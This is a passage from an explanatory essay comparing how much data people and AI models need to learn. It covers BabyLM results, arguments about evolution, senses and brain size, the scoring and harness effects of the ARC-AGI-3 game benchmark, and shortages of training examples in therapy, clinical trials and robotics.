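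Progress has slowed in the contest's larger, 100-million-word track. In 2025 no entry there beat GPT-BERT, the previous year's winner, on the average of the language tasks. The models also fell short of people on GLUE, a set of tests that includes judging whether one sentence follows from another. The 2026 edition adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, 2026). *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports a best English BLiMP score of 80.75% in the 100-million-word track on 6 May. GPT-BERT scored higher, at 86%, but the organisers have since rewritten their scoring software, so the two scores may not be strictly comparable.

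### Simpler speech and live teachers

Children might need less language than AI systems because adults speak to them simply, start with easy sentences and respond to what they say. The BabyLM experiments give some evidence on each of these explanations.

Training on simple speech made no consistent difference. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words got the same BLiMP score whether the words came from conversations with children or from Wikipedia. In another experiment, GPT-2 did better with a collection that was mostly speech. Arranging the text from easy to hard has been the contest's most popular idea, but it hasn't reliably helped either. Methods that choose material based on the model's predictions have had more effect.

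A child can also ask questions and have mistakes corrected, while a model in pretraining only reads the text it is given. In 2025 the organisers added a track in which a larger model could teach the contestant. In the winning entry, the contestant continued a story, and the teacher rewarded it for coherence, readability and creativity. The contestant averaged 54.4 on the language tasks, compared with 63.0 for the best version of GPT-BERT, which had no teacher. Charpentier and colleagues conclude that this kind of teaching is not yet as effective as ordinary pretraining.

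Bazin and colleagues infer that children and language models learn in different ways. They argue that if a model learned as a child does, more childlike training material should change its results. But children may also use information that transcripts leave out, such as who is speaking and what that person is looking at. The experiments are therefore evidence against the idea that simple speech and easy sentences could help models catch up, but they don't show how much these things help children.

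### What evolution supplies

If pretraining does for a model what evolution did for the human brain, it is unfair to compare the model's whole training with one human lifetime.

Patel replies that the genome is too small to contain anything like a pretrained model. He gives its size as 3 gigabytes, but its 3 billion or so base pairs carry two bits each, for a total of about 750 megabytes, which strengthens his argument. Leading models take up terabytes. The brain has around 100 trillion connections (synapses), so the genome has one bit for every 17,000 of them. It can't specify the strength of each connection, which is the brain's nearest equivalent to a model parameter.

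However, a small amount of inherited information can save a lot of data. In the earlier example of a program that learns which emails a company blocks, 20 bits, one for each feature, would be enough to mark which features to ignore. That information more than halved the number of emails the program needed. The size of the genome limits how many facts people can inherit, but not how useful an inherited way of learning can be.

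Patel accepts this and thinks evolution probably found both good settings for the learning process and good goals. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone has argued on Patel's podcast that the goals matter more. People are born with drives such as hunger, pain and curiosity, which direct their attention to useful experience. Some evidence comes from Agent57, a DeepMind program that received extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. It beat the standard human score on all 57 games in an Atari test, including games in which points are so rare that earlier programs rarely found any. But it needed far more play than a person does, so a reward for novelty can't be the whole explanation.

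If evolution mainly gave people a better way of learning, that would explain why they need less data than AI systems. The gap would still be a shortcoming of the machines, because they would lack a method that people have. For the same reason, Chollet would count inherited ways of learning as part of human intelligence.

Patel also argues that evolution can't explain why teaching a model new skills still takes so much expert work after pretraining. An educated person doesn't need 100 professors to learn another programming language. But AI companies employ hundreds of experts for each skill to write example answers and marking schemes, even though the models have already read trillions of tokens.

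### What children see and hear

Children learn from much more than words. Knoche estimates how much visual information a child receives by the age of 12:

1. About a million nerve fibres leave each eye, and each carries around 10 bits a second.
2. The two eyes see nearly the same scene, so together they supply only about 1.2 times as much information as one, or 12 million bits a second.
3. A child is awake for about 200 million seconds in 12 years, which gives 2.4 × 10^15 bits.
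4. A collection of 40 trillion tokens, at about 4 bits of information each, contains 1.6 × 10^14 bits.

On this estimate, a child's eyes supply about 15 times as much information as a leading model's training text. The ratio depends heavily on the assumptions. The figure of 10 bits per fibre comes from measurements on guinea pigs. Earlier assumptions by the AI researcher Yann LeCun would give a ratio of about 170. Counting the 16 bits used to store each token, instead of the information in it, lowers Knoche's ratio to about 4.

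The main difficulty for this explanation is that blind people receive none of this visual information, yet they are about as capable as anyone else. Byrnes adds that people who are both deaf and blind are also about as capable, except at tasks where sight or hearing matters directly.

How much the example of blind people proves depends on how much information the other senses supply. If Byrnes is right that vision accounts for over 99% of sensory data, a blind child receives less than a sixth of the information in the training text. Knoche suggests that hearing, touch and the sense of bodily position might together double the total, which would give a blind child about 15 times the information in the text. By his figures, the example shows only that vision isn't essential, and a child may still need a large amount of sensory experience of some kind.

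But raw bits are a poor measure of useful information, and Knoche has a better argument that doesn't depend on them. By the time a child hears the word "zebra", she can already recognise animals and stripes, so she only has to attach a name to something familiar. A model trained only on text has to work out what a zebra is from the words that appear near "zebra".

If this is the explanation, adding pictures should help a model learn language from less text. It hasn't done so yet in the BabyLM contest. The track for models that learn from both text and images had one entry in 2025, which did worse than the organisers' own models. The organisers suspect that the image data they supplied, which another network had already processed, may be holding contestants back, so this is weak evidence either way.

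A comparison that counts everything children see should also count everything they learn from it. In an online discussion about GPT-3, one participant objected that children learn to walk, handle objects and deal with other people as well as to speak. People should therefore prove more data-efficient whether we compare language input with language ability or all input with all abilities. It is unfair to count a child's entire sensory experience and then compare the child with a language model on text alone.

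### What earlier learning explains

People learn new tasks quickly partly because they already know a great deal about the world. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) tested how much this knowledge matters in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*. In their experiment, mentioned earlier, hiding familiar cues raised the time people took to finish a simple game from under two minutes to over 20. According to Knoche, the researchers replaced recognisable objects with plain blocks, added distracting blocks, hid which surfaces a player could stand on, made similar things look different, and turned the game on its side so that gravity pulled sideways.

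Each change slowed people down. In the hardest version, which hid the main cues about objects all at once, players explored almost at random, and many said they resorted to memorising moves. They still had some advantages over an untrained program, since they knew how to steer a character and expected objects to stay where they were.

The experiment shows that familiar cues can account for a tenfold difference in learning time on one small game. It doesn't measure how much of the difference between people and machines remains when both have the same prior. A commenter on Knoche's post mentioned one attempt to find out. Researchers gave a program built-in concepts of objects, physics, agents and goals, and it learned Atari-style games almost as efficiently as people. Byrnes replied that the program didn't use deep learning, the method of training many-layered neural networks that is used for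 today's language models, so it can't show that deep learning would do as well with the same built-in concepts.

Earlier learning can also explain only part of the gap. It helps explain how the teenager learns to drive in 30 hours, but the 17 years of experience she brings to her lessons contain only about 200 million words. What a child learns during those years can't explain why a whole childhood is enough, because that learning is part of what needs explaining.

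### Larger brains

Larger models usually need less text to reach the same loss, and the brain may be much larger than any model. Patel compares the brain's 100 trillion synapses with an estimated 5 trillion parameters in a leading model, which makes the brain 20 times as large if one synapse is equivalent to one parameter. Knoche's figures of 150 trillion synapses and 10 trillion parameters make it 15 times as large.

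Knoche argues that opposite limits shaped animal brains and AI models. A developer with a fixed amount of compute does best by balancing model size against data. An animal can't live for thousands of years to collect more data, but it can support a larger brain by eating more. Evolution therefore produced a very large network that learns from very little data.

The Chinchilla formula suggests that greater size explains only a small part of the ratio. With the corrected constants, a model 20 times as large as a compute-optimal one would need about a quarter of the text to reach the same loss, and Patel notes that even an infinitely large model would need only about ten times less. If the raw ratio is 50,000, a fourfold reduction leaves 12,500. But the formula describes ordinary training on fresh text, and nobody has tested it on anything like a brain-sized network with a childhood's worth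 of data.

The comparison of synapses with parameters is also doubtful. In 2021 David Beniaguev and colleagues needed an artificial network of five to eight layers to imitate a detailed simulation of a single brain cell, so one synapse might correspond to many parameters. Byrnes doubts that all this complexity matters. A physicist may need 22 parameters to describe a transistor, but in a computer it works as an on-off switch.

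Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, put more weight on size in the discussion about GPT-3. He estimated that a 20-year-old has read about 300 million tokens and heard half as many, but has also seen at least 10^16 pixels. He argued that once the pixels are counted, it isn't clear that people learn more efficiently than GPT-3 did. He thought they probably do, but that their advantage might be mild and come mainly from the brain's size, which he put at about 1,000 times GPT-3's. He described these as strong opinions that he held loosely.

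Models have since grown, and Patel estimates that the brain is now only about 20 times as large as the leading models. If size were the main explanation for the gap, these models should need much less data than GPT-3 did to reach the same ability. Developers haven't tested this directly, because they use the extra size to make models more capable rather than to train them on less text.

### Learning from the prompt

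All these comparisons start with an untrained model. Another participant in the GPT-3 discussion distinguished between total efficiency, which counts all examples from the start of training, and marginal efficiency, which counts only the further examples a trained model needs for a new task. GPT-3 had poor total efficiency but could pick up a new text task about as easily as a person. Knoche considers marginal efficiency the fairer comparison, because an adult who learns something new isn't starting from nothing either. Others think that examples in the prompt mostly help a model recall what it learned in training.

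*Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bazigaran and Sohn, 2025) compared people and models on the number game, a task that needs very few examples. A player sees one to four numbers that belong to a hidden concept and judges which other numbers from 1 to 100 also belong. The researchers gave 255 sets of examples to o1-mini, an OpenAI model, and compared its answers with earlier answers from people.

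When shown only the number 15, people accepted some nearby numbers and some multiples of five, while the model rarely accepted anything but 15. Given 15 and 70, both inferred a rule. With four examples, the model's answers matched an ideal reasoner's about as closely as people's did.

The difference probably comes from how people and AI systems weigh the possible concepts. If examples are picked at random from the concept, "only the number 15" makes the example 15 certain, while "multiples of five" gives it a probability of 1 in 20. A player who looks only at how well each concept predicts the data will therefore choose "only the number 15". People also consider how plausible each concept is before seeing any examples, and a concept with a single member is unusual. A second example, 70, rules out "only the number 15". "Multiples of five" now gives the two examples a probability of 1 in 400,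 compared with 1 in 3,136 for "any number from 15 to 70", so it is the better choice even without a prior.

This is evidence that people generalise from a single example and o1-mini does not. It isn't strong evidence that o1-mini learns badly, because the game has no correct answer after one example and the study measured how closely the model resembled people, not how often it was right. The other models tested, including GPT-4o, showed less systematic patterns than o1-mini. All of these models are old by 2026 standards, and Bazigaran and Sohn recommend testing newer ones.

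The marginal count also leaves out the text a model must be trained on before it can learn in context. Charpentier and colleagues considered testing BabyLM models by prompting alone, without fine-tuning them for each task, but concluded that the models had been trained on too little text for robust in-context learning to emerge. They cite research showing that the necessary mechanism forms only after training on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, 12 to 25 times the number of words a person encounters by adulthood. A model may therefore match a person at learning from three examples, but with ordinary training it gains that ability only after processing more text than anyone reads in a lifetime.

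The marginal count is the right measure for a user deciding how many examples to supply, while the total count is the right measure for judging whether machines learn as well as people from the start.

### Is a method missing?

Patel thinks people are thousands to millions of times more sample-efficient than current models and that none of the usual explanations accounts for this. He concludes that "humans are on a different scaling curve altogether", which means enlarging current models won't close the gap. He also doubts that training methods have become much more sample-efficient in recent years, and attributes most of the progress to more and better data.

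Byrnes agrees that something important is missing. He expects researchers to find a different kind of algorithm that learns a model of the world, plans with it and keeps learning for as long as it runs. He has guessed that such a system could reach human level after training on a single gaming graphics chip. He bases that guess mainly on his estimate of how much computation the brain does, and sample efficiency is a minor part of his case.

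Knoche argues that most of the gap disappears once the comparison is fair. He attributes the rest to developers not yet having combined several known techniques on a large scale, including planning with a learned model, replaying old experience, better rewards and continual learning. He expects these techniques to save data by using more compute, so he thinks training a human-level system would take at least 1,000 times as much compute as the best gaming chip can provide. Kokotajlo's argument about GPT-3 goes further by leaving open whether any gap remains once we allow for sensory data and brain size.

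Byrnes has conceded that one version of the size argument is coherent. Brains could be like enormous language models, and their size could explain both why they need so little data and why AI hasn't caught up. He rejects this version because brains differ from language models in other ways, such as how they keep learning and how their circuits are arranged.

Knoche is right that the largest ratios compare learners with different experience and different abilities, and the BLiMP results support him on basic grammar. But the techniques he relies on have so far greatly reduced the data needed mainly in narrow settings such as Atari games. Language models have typically gotten only two to five times as much out of a fixed supply of text. Knoche's view that the same ideas will work across everything a person learns is still a prediction, and Patel and Byrnes have good reason to doubt it.

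People who believe a method is missing can disagree about how soon human-level AI will arrive. Byrnes thinks that someone could find the method and then need very little hardware. Yarrow Bouchard, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes from the same gap that human-level AI isn't near, because nobody knows how to close the gap.

Patel and Knoche agree that AI systems can be very useful without learning as efficiently as people. A company pays for training once and can then use the result in billions of conversations. Knoche adds that even if models always needed 100 times as much data as people, they could still take over many jobs. People would keep an advantage only where automating the work, including collecting the data, costs more than the wages saved and the work also requires adapting to new situations faster than developers can train a model for them.

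## Tests that score how efficiently a system learns

Most tests of AI systems score the answers and ignore how the system learned to give them. To score learning instead, an examiner can give every learner the same amount of experience and compare the results, as in the two-hour Atari test and the BabyLM Challenge. The examiner can also set a target and measure how much experience each learner needs to reach it. ARC-AGI-3, a collection of video games that ARC Prize released in March 2026, takes the second approach, counting the actions a player needs to reach the target in games the player has never seen.

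ARC Prize's earlier tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, are sets of grid puzzles. Chollet published the first in 2019 as ARC, and the second is a harder version from 2025. Both give every test-taker the same few examples, so they can't show who needed fewer. The score depends only on whether the final grid is right, so it doesn't show whether a test-taker had practiced on similar puzzles.

ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) argues that leading models have had such practice, whether or not their developers intended it. A developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times. As evidence, the paper reports that when ARC Prize gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think grids of plain numbers without naming the test, the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning, which matches ARC's colour code.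 The model had evidently seen ARC material, although this doesn't show how much that raised its score.

In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) conclude that current systems reason well only in fields their training covers. By July 2026, the two older tests also left little room for higher scores. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2.

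### Games without instructions

In an ARC-AGI-3 game, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. In one game, the player has to work out that it is carrying a symbol, that stepping on certain markers rotates the symbol, and that it must reach a goal with the matching shape before its energy runs out. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reactions don't help.

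Each game has several levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later ones combine rules the player has already discovered. The designers left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". A player should need only Core Knowledge, the basic notions that Chollet assumes everyone has.

ARC Prize published 25 of the 135 games as a demonstration and keeps the other 110 private, half for testing commercial models and half for a competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and mostly use different rules. To check that two games were different enough, the designers asked whether one program could solve both and still be less than half as long as two separate programs. If so, the games were probably too similar.

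ARC Prize paid 486 members of the public to play candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game once, and the designers considered a game only if at least two of them finished every level. The human baseline for a level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it, or the higher of the two middle values if an even number of people did.

ARC Prize's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least some people solved each game, not that a typical person would solve them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. The human baseline is also stricter than "the average person" suggests, because it leaves out everyone who got stuck.

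### Counting actions

The score for a completed level is:

level score = (human baseline / system's actions)²

If the human baseline is 10 actions and the system takes 100, the ratio is 0.1 and its square is 0.01, so the system scores 1%. A system that takes 20 actions scores 25%. Without the squaring it would score 50%, which ARC Prize considered too generous.

In practice, a system that needed 100 actions would score zero on that level, because ARC Prize saves money by stopping an official run once the system has used five times the human median, here 50 actions. The cutoff has little effect on scores, since a system that finished on its 50th action would get only 4%.

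A system that beats the baseline can earn at most 115% for a level, so one lucky shortcut can't dominate the result. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15. If a system finishes three levels as efficiently as people do and then gets stuck, it scores 6/15, or 40%. If it takes twice as many actions as people do on each of the three, it scores 10%. No game score can exceed 100%, and the final result is the average over all the games.

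The count includes both the actions a player takes to learn the rules and those it takes to win once it knows them, so a system that plans well can score well even if it learns slowly. Suppose a person explores for 10 actions and then finishes the level in 40. A system that explores for 20 and also finishes in 40 scores 69%. If it explores for 20 but then finds a 30-action route, it scores 100%, even though it explored twice as much as the person.

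### What the score leaves out

ARC-AGI-3 starts its count at the first move of a new game, so neither a model's pretraining data nor a person's decades of experience lowers the score. It therefore measures sample efficiency within a new task (marginal efficiency) rather than total efficiency from the start of training.

Also, only inputs that affect the game count as actions, so a model can reason at length or run its own programs between moves without lowering its score. The paper *ARC-AGI-3* describes the action count as a single measure of data, time, compute and risk. This is reasonable for data and risk, because fewer moves mean fewer observations and fewer chances to lose. But a system could raise its score by spending an hour and a hundred dollars on calculation to save one move.

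Testing GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI model with the best results so far, cost $26,098 for 55 games in one setup, or about $475 a game. Human testers received roughly $13 for each game they tried, before bonuses, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Most of that $13 paid for their time. ARC Prize estimates that the energy a person's brain uses during a game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity.

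The competition for open-source systems does limit entrants to one graphics chip and nine hours, with no internet connection. If the hidden set contains all 55 games, nine hours allows about ten minutes a game. That is close to the 8.1 minutes that a successful human attempt typically took, although a program can play several games at once. Scores under these limits are much lower. ARC Prize gave its first milestone prize, for the period up to 30 June, to a small language model that plays by writing and running Python code. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) lists its score as 1.21 out of 100 and reports 16.53 for a newer system.

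### From under 1% to 62.7%

ARC Prize (2026) launched the test on 25 March and reported a score of 0.26% for frontier AI. The paper's April revision gives 0.50% for the best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A model that finishes only the tutorial of a six-level game, as efficiently as a person, earns 1/21 of that game's points, so it could reach 0.5% by doing this in six of the 55 games and failing everything else.

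Later models did much better under the same kind of test:

| Model | Score on the private test games |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (at the March release) | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.5 (spring) | 0.43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (by July) | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% |

The early failures were mostly failures to learn. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 recordings of the models' play and reasoning. The models usually noticed what a key did but failed to work out from this how the game worked. They also mistook the games for familiar ones such as Tetris or Breakout and wasted actions on rules that didn't apply.

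Models sometimes won a level without understanding it. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions while acting on the false theory that a click teleported its character, which worked because the level was forgiving. The second level required pushing shapes into matching places, and the model kept its theory and never recovered. Completing a single level is therefore weak evidence of learning, so it makes sense that later levels carry more weight in the score.

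### Remembering between moves

GPT-6 Astra has two official scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, because ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to the game. It sends the model each new frame, passes the model's action back to the game, and controls how much of the earlier play the model can see.

The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface. Notes the model writes in its reply carry over to the next turn, but the harness discards the private reasoning behind the reply. When OpenAI examined the version in use in July, it also found that the harness deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold at most about 42 frames. A person playing under these conditions could think about the current move but would have to rely on written notes for everything earlier.

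OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol with two settings that keep more of the model's history, both of which OpenAI already uses in its own products. Retained reasoning gives the model access to its earlier private reasoning, and compaction summarises the older part of a long record instead of deleting it. With the same parameters, the model's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced only about a sixth as much text.

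OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that it avoids settings specific to one provider so that comparisons stay fair. In September, though, ARC Prize ran both kinds of test itself and found an even larger difference in percentage points. Its second harness, the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's reasoning between requests and uses compaction. These are Astra's scores on the private test games at five of the six settings for how much the model reasons before acting:

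| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better using the adapter with reasoning set to "none" than using the Standard harness at maximum effort. The "none" setting should leave little private reasoning to preserve, so much of the gain probably came from better handling of the record of play. When Astra solved a game with both harnesses, the adapter runs were also about 3.7 times as fast and used 49% fewer tokens.

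The Standard scores are the right ones for comparing models. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different harnesses. On the same harness, the increase is from 7.8% to 62.7%.

Comparing Astra with people is harder. Human testers remembered their own reasoning from move to move, which makes the adapter seem the fairer setup. But they had no written notes, while Astra had notes in both setups. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. That may be a good requirement for AGI, but a model that fails it may have trouble keeping notes rather than learning from few observations. The adapter score is a better measure of how many observations Astra needs when it can remember them.

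### Fewer actions than people

In the adapter run at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected that people would still need fewer actions than machines even after machines could finish the games. It now sees a nearly all-or-nothing pattern, in which a leading model that understands a game's rules usually plays about as efficiently as people do.

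This is strong evidence against the claim that AI systems always need far more trials than people to learn something new. It is also much newer than the experiment with o1-mini and the number game. It is less clear how much of the advantage comes from learning the rules sooner, since a system that plans shorter routes also saves actions. Astra's notes suggest that it did both, because it used a compact code to record where objects were, what the controls did and which moves it would make next.

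Software can also supply much of the method. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, built a harness in which a model learns a game by writing a program that imitates it:

1. The model writes a program that predicts the next frame from the current one and the chosen action.
2. The harness replays every move so far and reports where the program's predictions were wrong.
3. The model searches inside the program for a series of moves that should win, or that would test an uncertain rule.
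4. The harness makes those moves in the real game and stops as soon as a prediction fails.

On the public games, four model configurations scored between 1.2% and 20.2% in the basic harness and between 86.1% and 99.2% in Schema. Claude Fable 5, the best of them, scored 58.7% in its ordinary programming tool, which also let it keep notes and run code. With Schema, it needed 57% of the total actions humans took. The search inside the program uses no real moves, as with EfficientZero's imagined games.

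Zeng and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed, using Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten hardest public games. The full version scored 72.9%. It scored 58.8% when the model had to describe the rules in ordinary prose, and 52.4% when the harness no longer stopped after a failed prediction. In one game, the version that didn't stop assumed that refuelling stations were reusable. It made 42 more moves after the first sign that they weren't, and ran out of energy.

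Zeng and colleagues infer that leading models already have the ability to understand unfamiliar environments and need the right harness to use it. But their harness also supplies a good research method designed by people, which Chollet would count as part of the designers' intelligence. The ARC-AGI-3 results also cover only the public games, and success there may not carry over to other games. When ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, one harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game and left it at 0% on a third.

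### Practice on similar games

Developers can't train on the private games, but they can train on thousands of invented games of the same general kind. The paper *ARC-AGI-3* calls this domain-specific overfitting and says that official scores should discount it as far as possible. ARC Prize can refuse to use harnesses built for the test, but it can't tell from a score what a commercial model was trained on beforehand.

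The timing of Astra's release gives some reason for caution. Zeng and colleagues note that models whose training data ended before the public games appeared have scored at most 30% in the basic harness. Astra came out more than five months after the games. This fits the suspicion that OpenAI trained Astra on similar games, but it fits ordinary progress just as well, and neither ARC Prize nor Zeng and colleagues offer direct evidence of such training.

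A better check is to give the model another kind of unfamiliar game. DiG-bench, a test from August 2026, uses short strings of letters, numbers and symbols instead of coloured grids. The player again has to discover the rules and how to win. Zeng and colleagues gave Astra the 21 public DiG-bench games in a basic harness. It won 11 at medium effort, 16 at high effort and 19 at maximum effort. The test appeared only about a month before Astra's release, so Astra's developers had little time to prepare for it. The result suggests that Astra's ability to discover rules extends beyond ARC-AGI-3, though the DiG-bench games are also small puzzles with rules that a person invented.

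Even if Astra did practise on similar games, it may have learned something general. People who have played many video games also know to press every key once and watch what changes. Such practice makes someone a better learner, and not just better at this family of games, if the habit carries over to other kinds of tasks, but ARC-AGI-3 alone can't show how far it does.

### Is it mainly a test of seeing?

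Banwait argues that models fail these games mostly because they misread the screen, and rarely because they plan badly. A person sees at once that a block is inside a box, whereas a model that receives 4,096 numbers has to work this out from their positions. If Banwait is right, a system that would learn well from clearer input may still score low because it misreads the screen.

On the first level of the game with the rotating symbol, Gemini 3.1 Pro received the screen as numbers, made 200 to 300 moves and failed. When Banwait gave it a picture, it finished in 12 to 24 moves. With a picture, a description of the layout and the ability to write search programs, it needed 6, compared with about 10 for people. But these results come from a single trial of each version on one easy level, and the last version also gave the model a new way to plan.

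Banwait's larger runs support the claim less clearly. The system can compute a short briefing for the model that lists measured facts, such as which objects are within reach, separately from guesses about what the objects are for. Across the 25 public games, one run without the briefing scored 59.4% and one with it scored 63.5%, but two runs can differ by that much for other reasons. Both scores are far above the 16.53 from the hidden games, where the system also had the briefing, although the scoring differs slightly.

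OpenAI's July experiment also counts against a purely visual explanation. GPT-5.6 Sol received each frame as text, yet its score nearly tripled when it could remember more. Perception and memory both matter in these games, so a low score could result from weakness in either, or from slowness in working out the rules. A high score is easier to interpret because a system needs all three abilities to get one.

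### Why ARC Prize doesn't call it AGI

TNW reports that OpenAI declared the AGI era based on Astra's 99.9% score on ARC Prize's test. ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress but says it is "not claiming that it is AGI". Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". ARC Prize had already said at the launch in March that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI.

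ARC Prize's definition of AGI covers every skill that people can learn, while the games in ARC-AGI-3 test one narrow kind. A model can become much better at learning new games without knowing more about medicine or law, so a higher score on ARC-AGI-3 may not mean greater ability elsewhere. According to TNW, the testing firm Artificial Analysis initially gave Astra 61 on its broad index of capability, the same as the model it replaced, although Astra's Standard score on ARC-AGI-3 was eight times as high. The firm has since revised that index.

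The games are also easier to learn from than most of the world because their rules are deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same situation always has the same result. One well-chosen move can therefore answer a question that even an excellent learner would need repeated trials to answer if results varied by chance.

The test also doesn't check whether a system keeps what it has learned. Astra carries its notes from level to level, but only within one game. It starts the 55th game with the same parameters as the first, whereas a person who plays nine games in a session can apply what they learned in the early games to the later ones.

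## Domains where examples are scarce

An ARC-AGI-3 game responds to every move immediately, so a program gains experience as fast as it can choose moves. Feedback usually takes longer in the real world. A doctor who changes a patient's treatment may wait months to see whether it worked, and running a thousand copies of a program would not shorten that wait.

No learner can take in examples faster than they become available. When an AI system and a person depend on the same supply, the ratio of their learning times is N(AI) / N(person), because the system no longer has a faster experience rate to offset its lower sample efficiency. If AlphaStar could have played only 2,000 hours a year, like the professional in the earlier comparison, its training would have taken about 58,000 years instead of 44 days.

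### Unrecorded, slow and short-lived examples

Some examples exist but usually go unrecorded. Bouchard's main case is psychotherapy. Nearly all sessions are kept unrecorded for privacy, and even professors of clinical psychology have trouble finding sessions they can show their students. Companies and governments negotiate many of their most important deals in private. There may be few or no videos of a factory worker using an obscure machine.

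Some examples don't exist yet because they take years to produce. A clinical trial that follows patients for five years takes five years to give its result, however fast the computer that analyses the data. Ten such trials, each building on the results of the last, would take 50 years.

Examples can also go out of date before a learner has enough of them. Suppose a bank sees 20 cases a day of a new fraud, and the criminals change their method every month, so each method produces about 600 cases. Learner B from the first section needs ten examples, so it is ready within a day. Learner A could process all 600 in 36 minutes, but it needs 1,000, and the method changes before that many exist.

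Bouchard makes a similar point about StarCraft II. Five games in one sitting favour AlphaStar, but 100 games over a month would favour a professional, who could study and exploit the program's habits. Some leading players suspected that AlphaStar's win rate levelled off because the small group at the top played it repeatedly.

Each shortage calls for a different remedy:

| Shortage | Examples | What would relieve it |
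|---|---|---|
| Unrecorded | Therapy, private negotiation | Consent, and money for recording |
| Slow | Clinical trials, long projects | More trials at once, or an accurate simulator |
| Short-lived | New frauds, changing strategies | Learning from fewer examples |

Code, mathematics and games have none of these problems. A computer can run a program's tests in seconds and check a formal proof without human help, so a developer can generate as much practice as the hardware allows. Knoche notes that AI companies have concentrated their reinforcement learning on such fields, so progress there is a poor guide to progress in fields where a single attempt takes a year.

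### Paying experts for examples

Developers can pay people to produce examples that nobody has recorded. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel points to job listings from Mercor and Surge, two companies that supply training data, for specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files, lawyers to write realistic securities filings, and consultants to write template market research. He says the industry earns billions of dollars a year and will soon earn tens of billions, but gives no source for these figures.

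The AI researcher Andrew Ng described the same piecemeal process in late 2025, in The Batch's *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3, Runway’s Interactive Worlds, Disney’s Alliance With OpenAI*. To teach a model a particular programming language or a niche in healthcare or finance, researchers may have to find or generate a lot of text on it, remove duplicates and poor material, and paraphrase the rest. To teach it to use a web browser, they may have to build many simulated websites for it to practise on.

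Patel thinks open models, whose parameters anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by only about four months because data matters more than methods. A competitor can collect a model's answers and train on them but can't see the methods used to build it, so he argues that catching up would be harder if methods mattered more. This argument is suggestive at best, since competitors can also learn methods by reading the same research and hiring from the same pool of people.

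Paying for more examples relieves a shortage only when an expert can demonstrate the task in a reasonable time. A lawyer can write a sample filing in a day, but the outcome of a five-year drug trial isn't available for five years, however much is spent.

### Robots

The internet holds trillions of words but few recordings of robots handling objects, so companies have had to pay to make their own. Patel says limited hardware isn't the main obstacle, because a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours. He says even millions of hours of recorded demonstrations haven't been enough for AI systems to do complex, open-ended tasks with the same machines.

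*GE-Act 2.0* (AgiBot Research Team, 2026) measured the effect of more data. The researchers trained four versions of a model and tested each on 100 tasks, such as pouring, stacking and wiping, with objects and surroundings absent from the training data. The team used two types of robot, one of which supplied less than 2% of the data.

| Hours of data | Success, main robot | Success, robot with little data |
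|---|---|---|
| 300 | 17.1% | 13.4% |
| 1,200 | 22.6% | 21.0% |
| 5,000 | 27.3% | 23.5% |
| 30,000 | 44.1% | 31.1% |

These hours cover only the final stage of training. All four versions started from components that the team had pretrained on tens of thousands of hours of video and robot recordings. The larger runs could also use more compute, so the extra data may not explain all of the improvement.

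On the main robot, the success rate rose by about 6.5 percentage points per doubling of data over the last sixfold increase. At that rate, reaching 95% success would take roughly seven million hours of data, or a year's full-time work for about 3,500 people. Nobody knows whether the rate would hold, but the calculation shows why robotics companies treat data as a matter of cost. Many people can record demonstrations at once, so collecting the data need not take long.

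The robots also tended to succeed more often at skills with more relevant data, with a correlation of 0.80 across skills. They failed all 240 attempts to work a zip, a skill with only 16.4 hours of data, although zips are also mechanically difficult. But experience with one robot helped the other. The robot with little data succeeded in 20% of its attempts to flip objects, with only 1.2 hours of its own flipping data.

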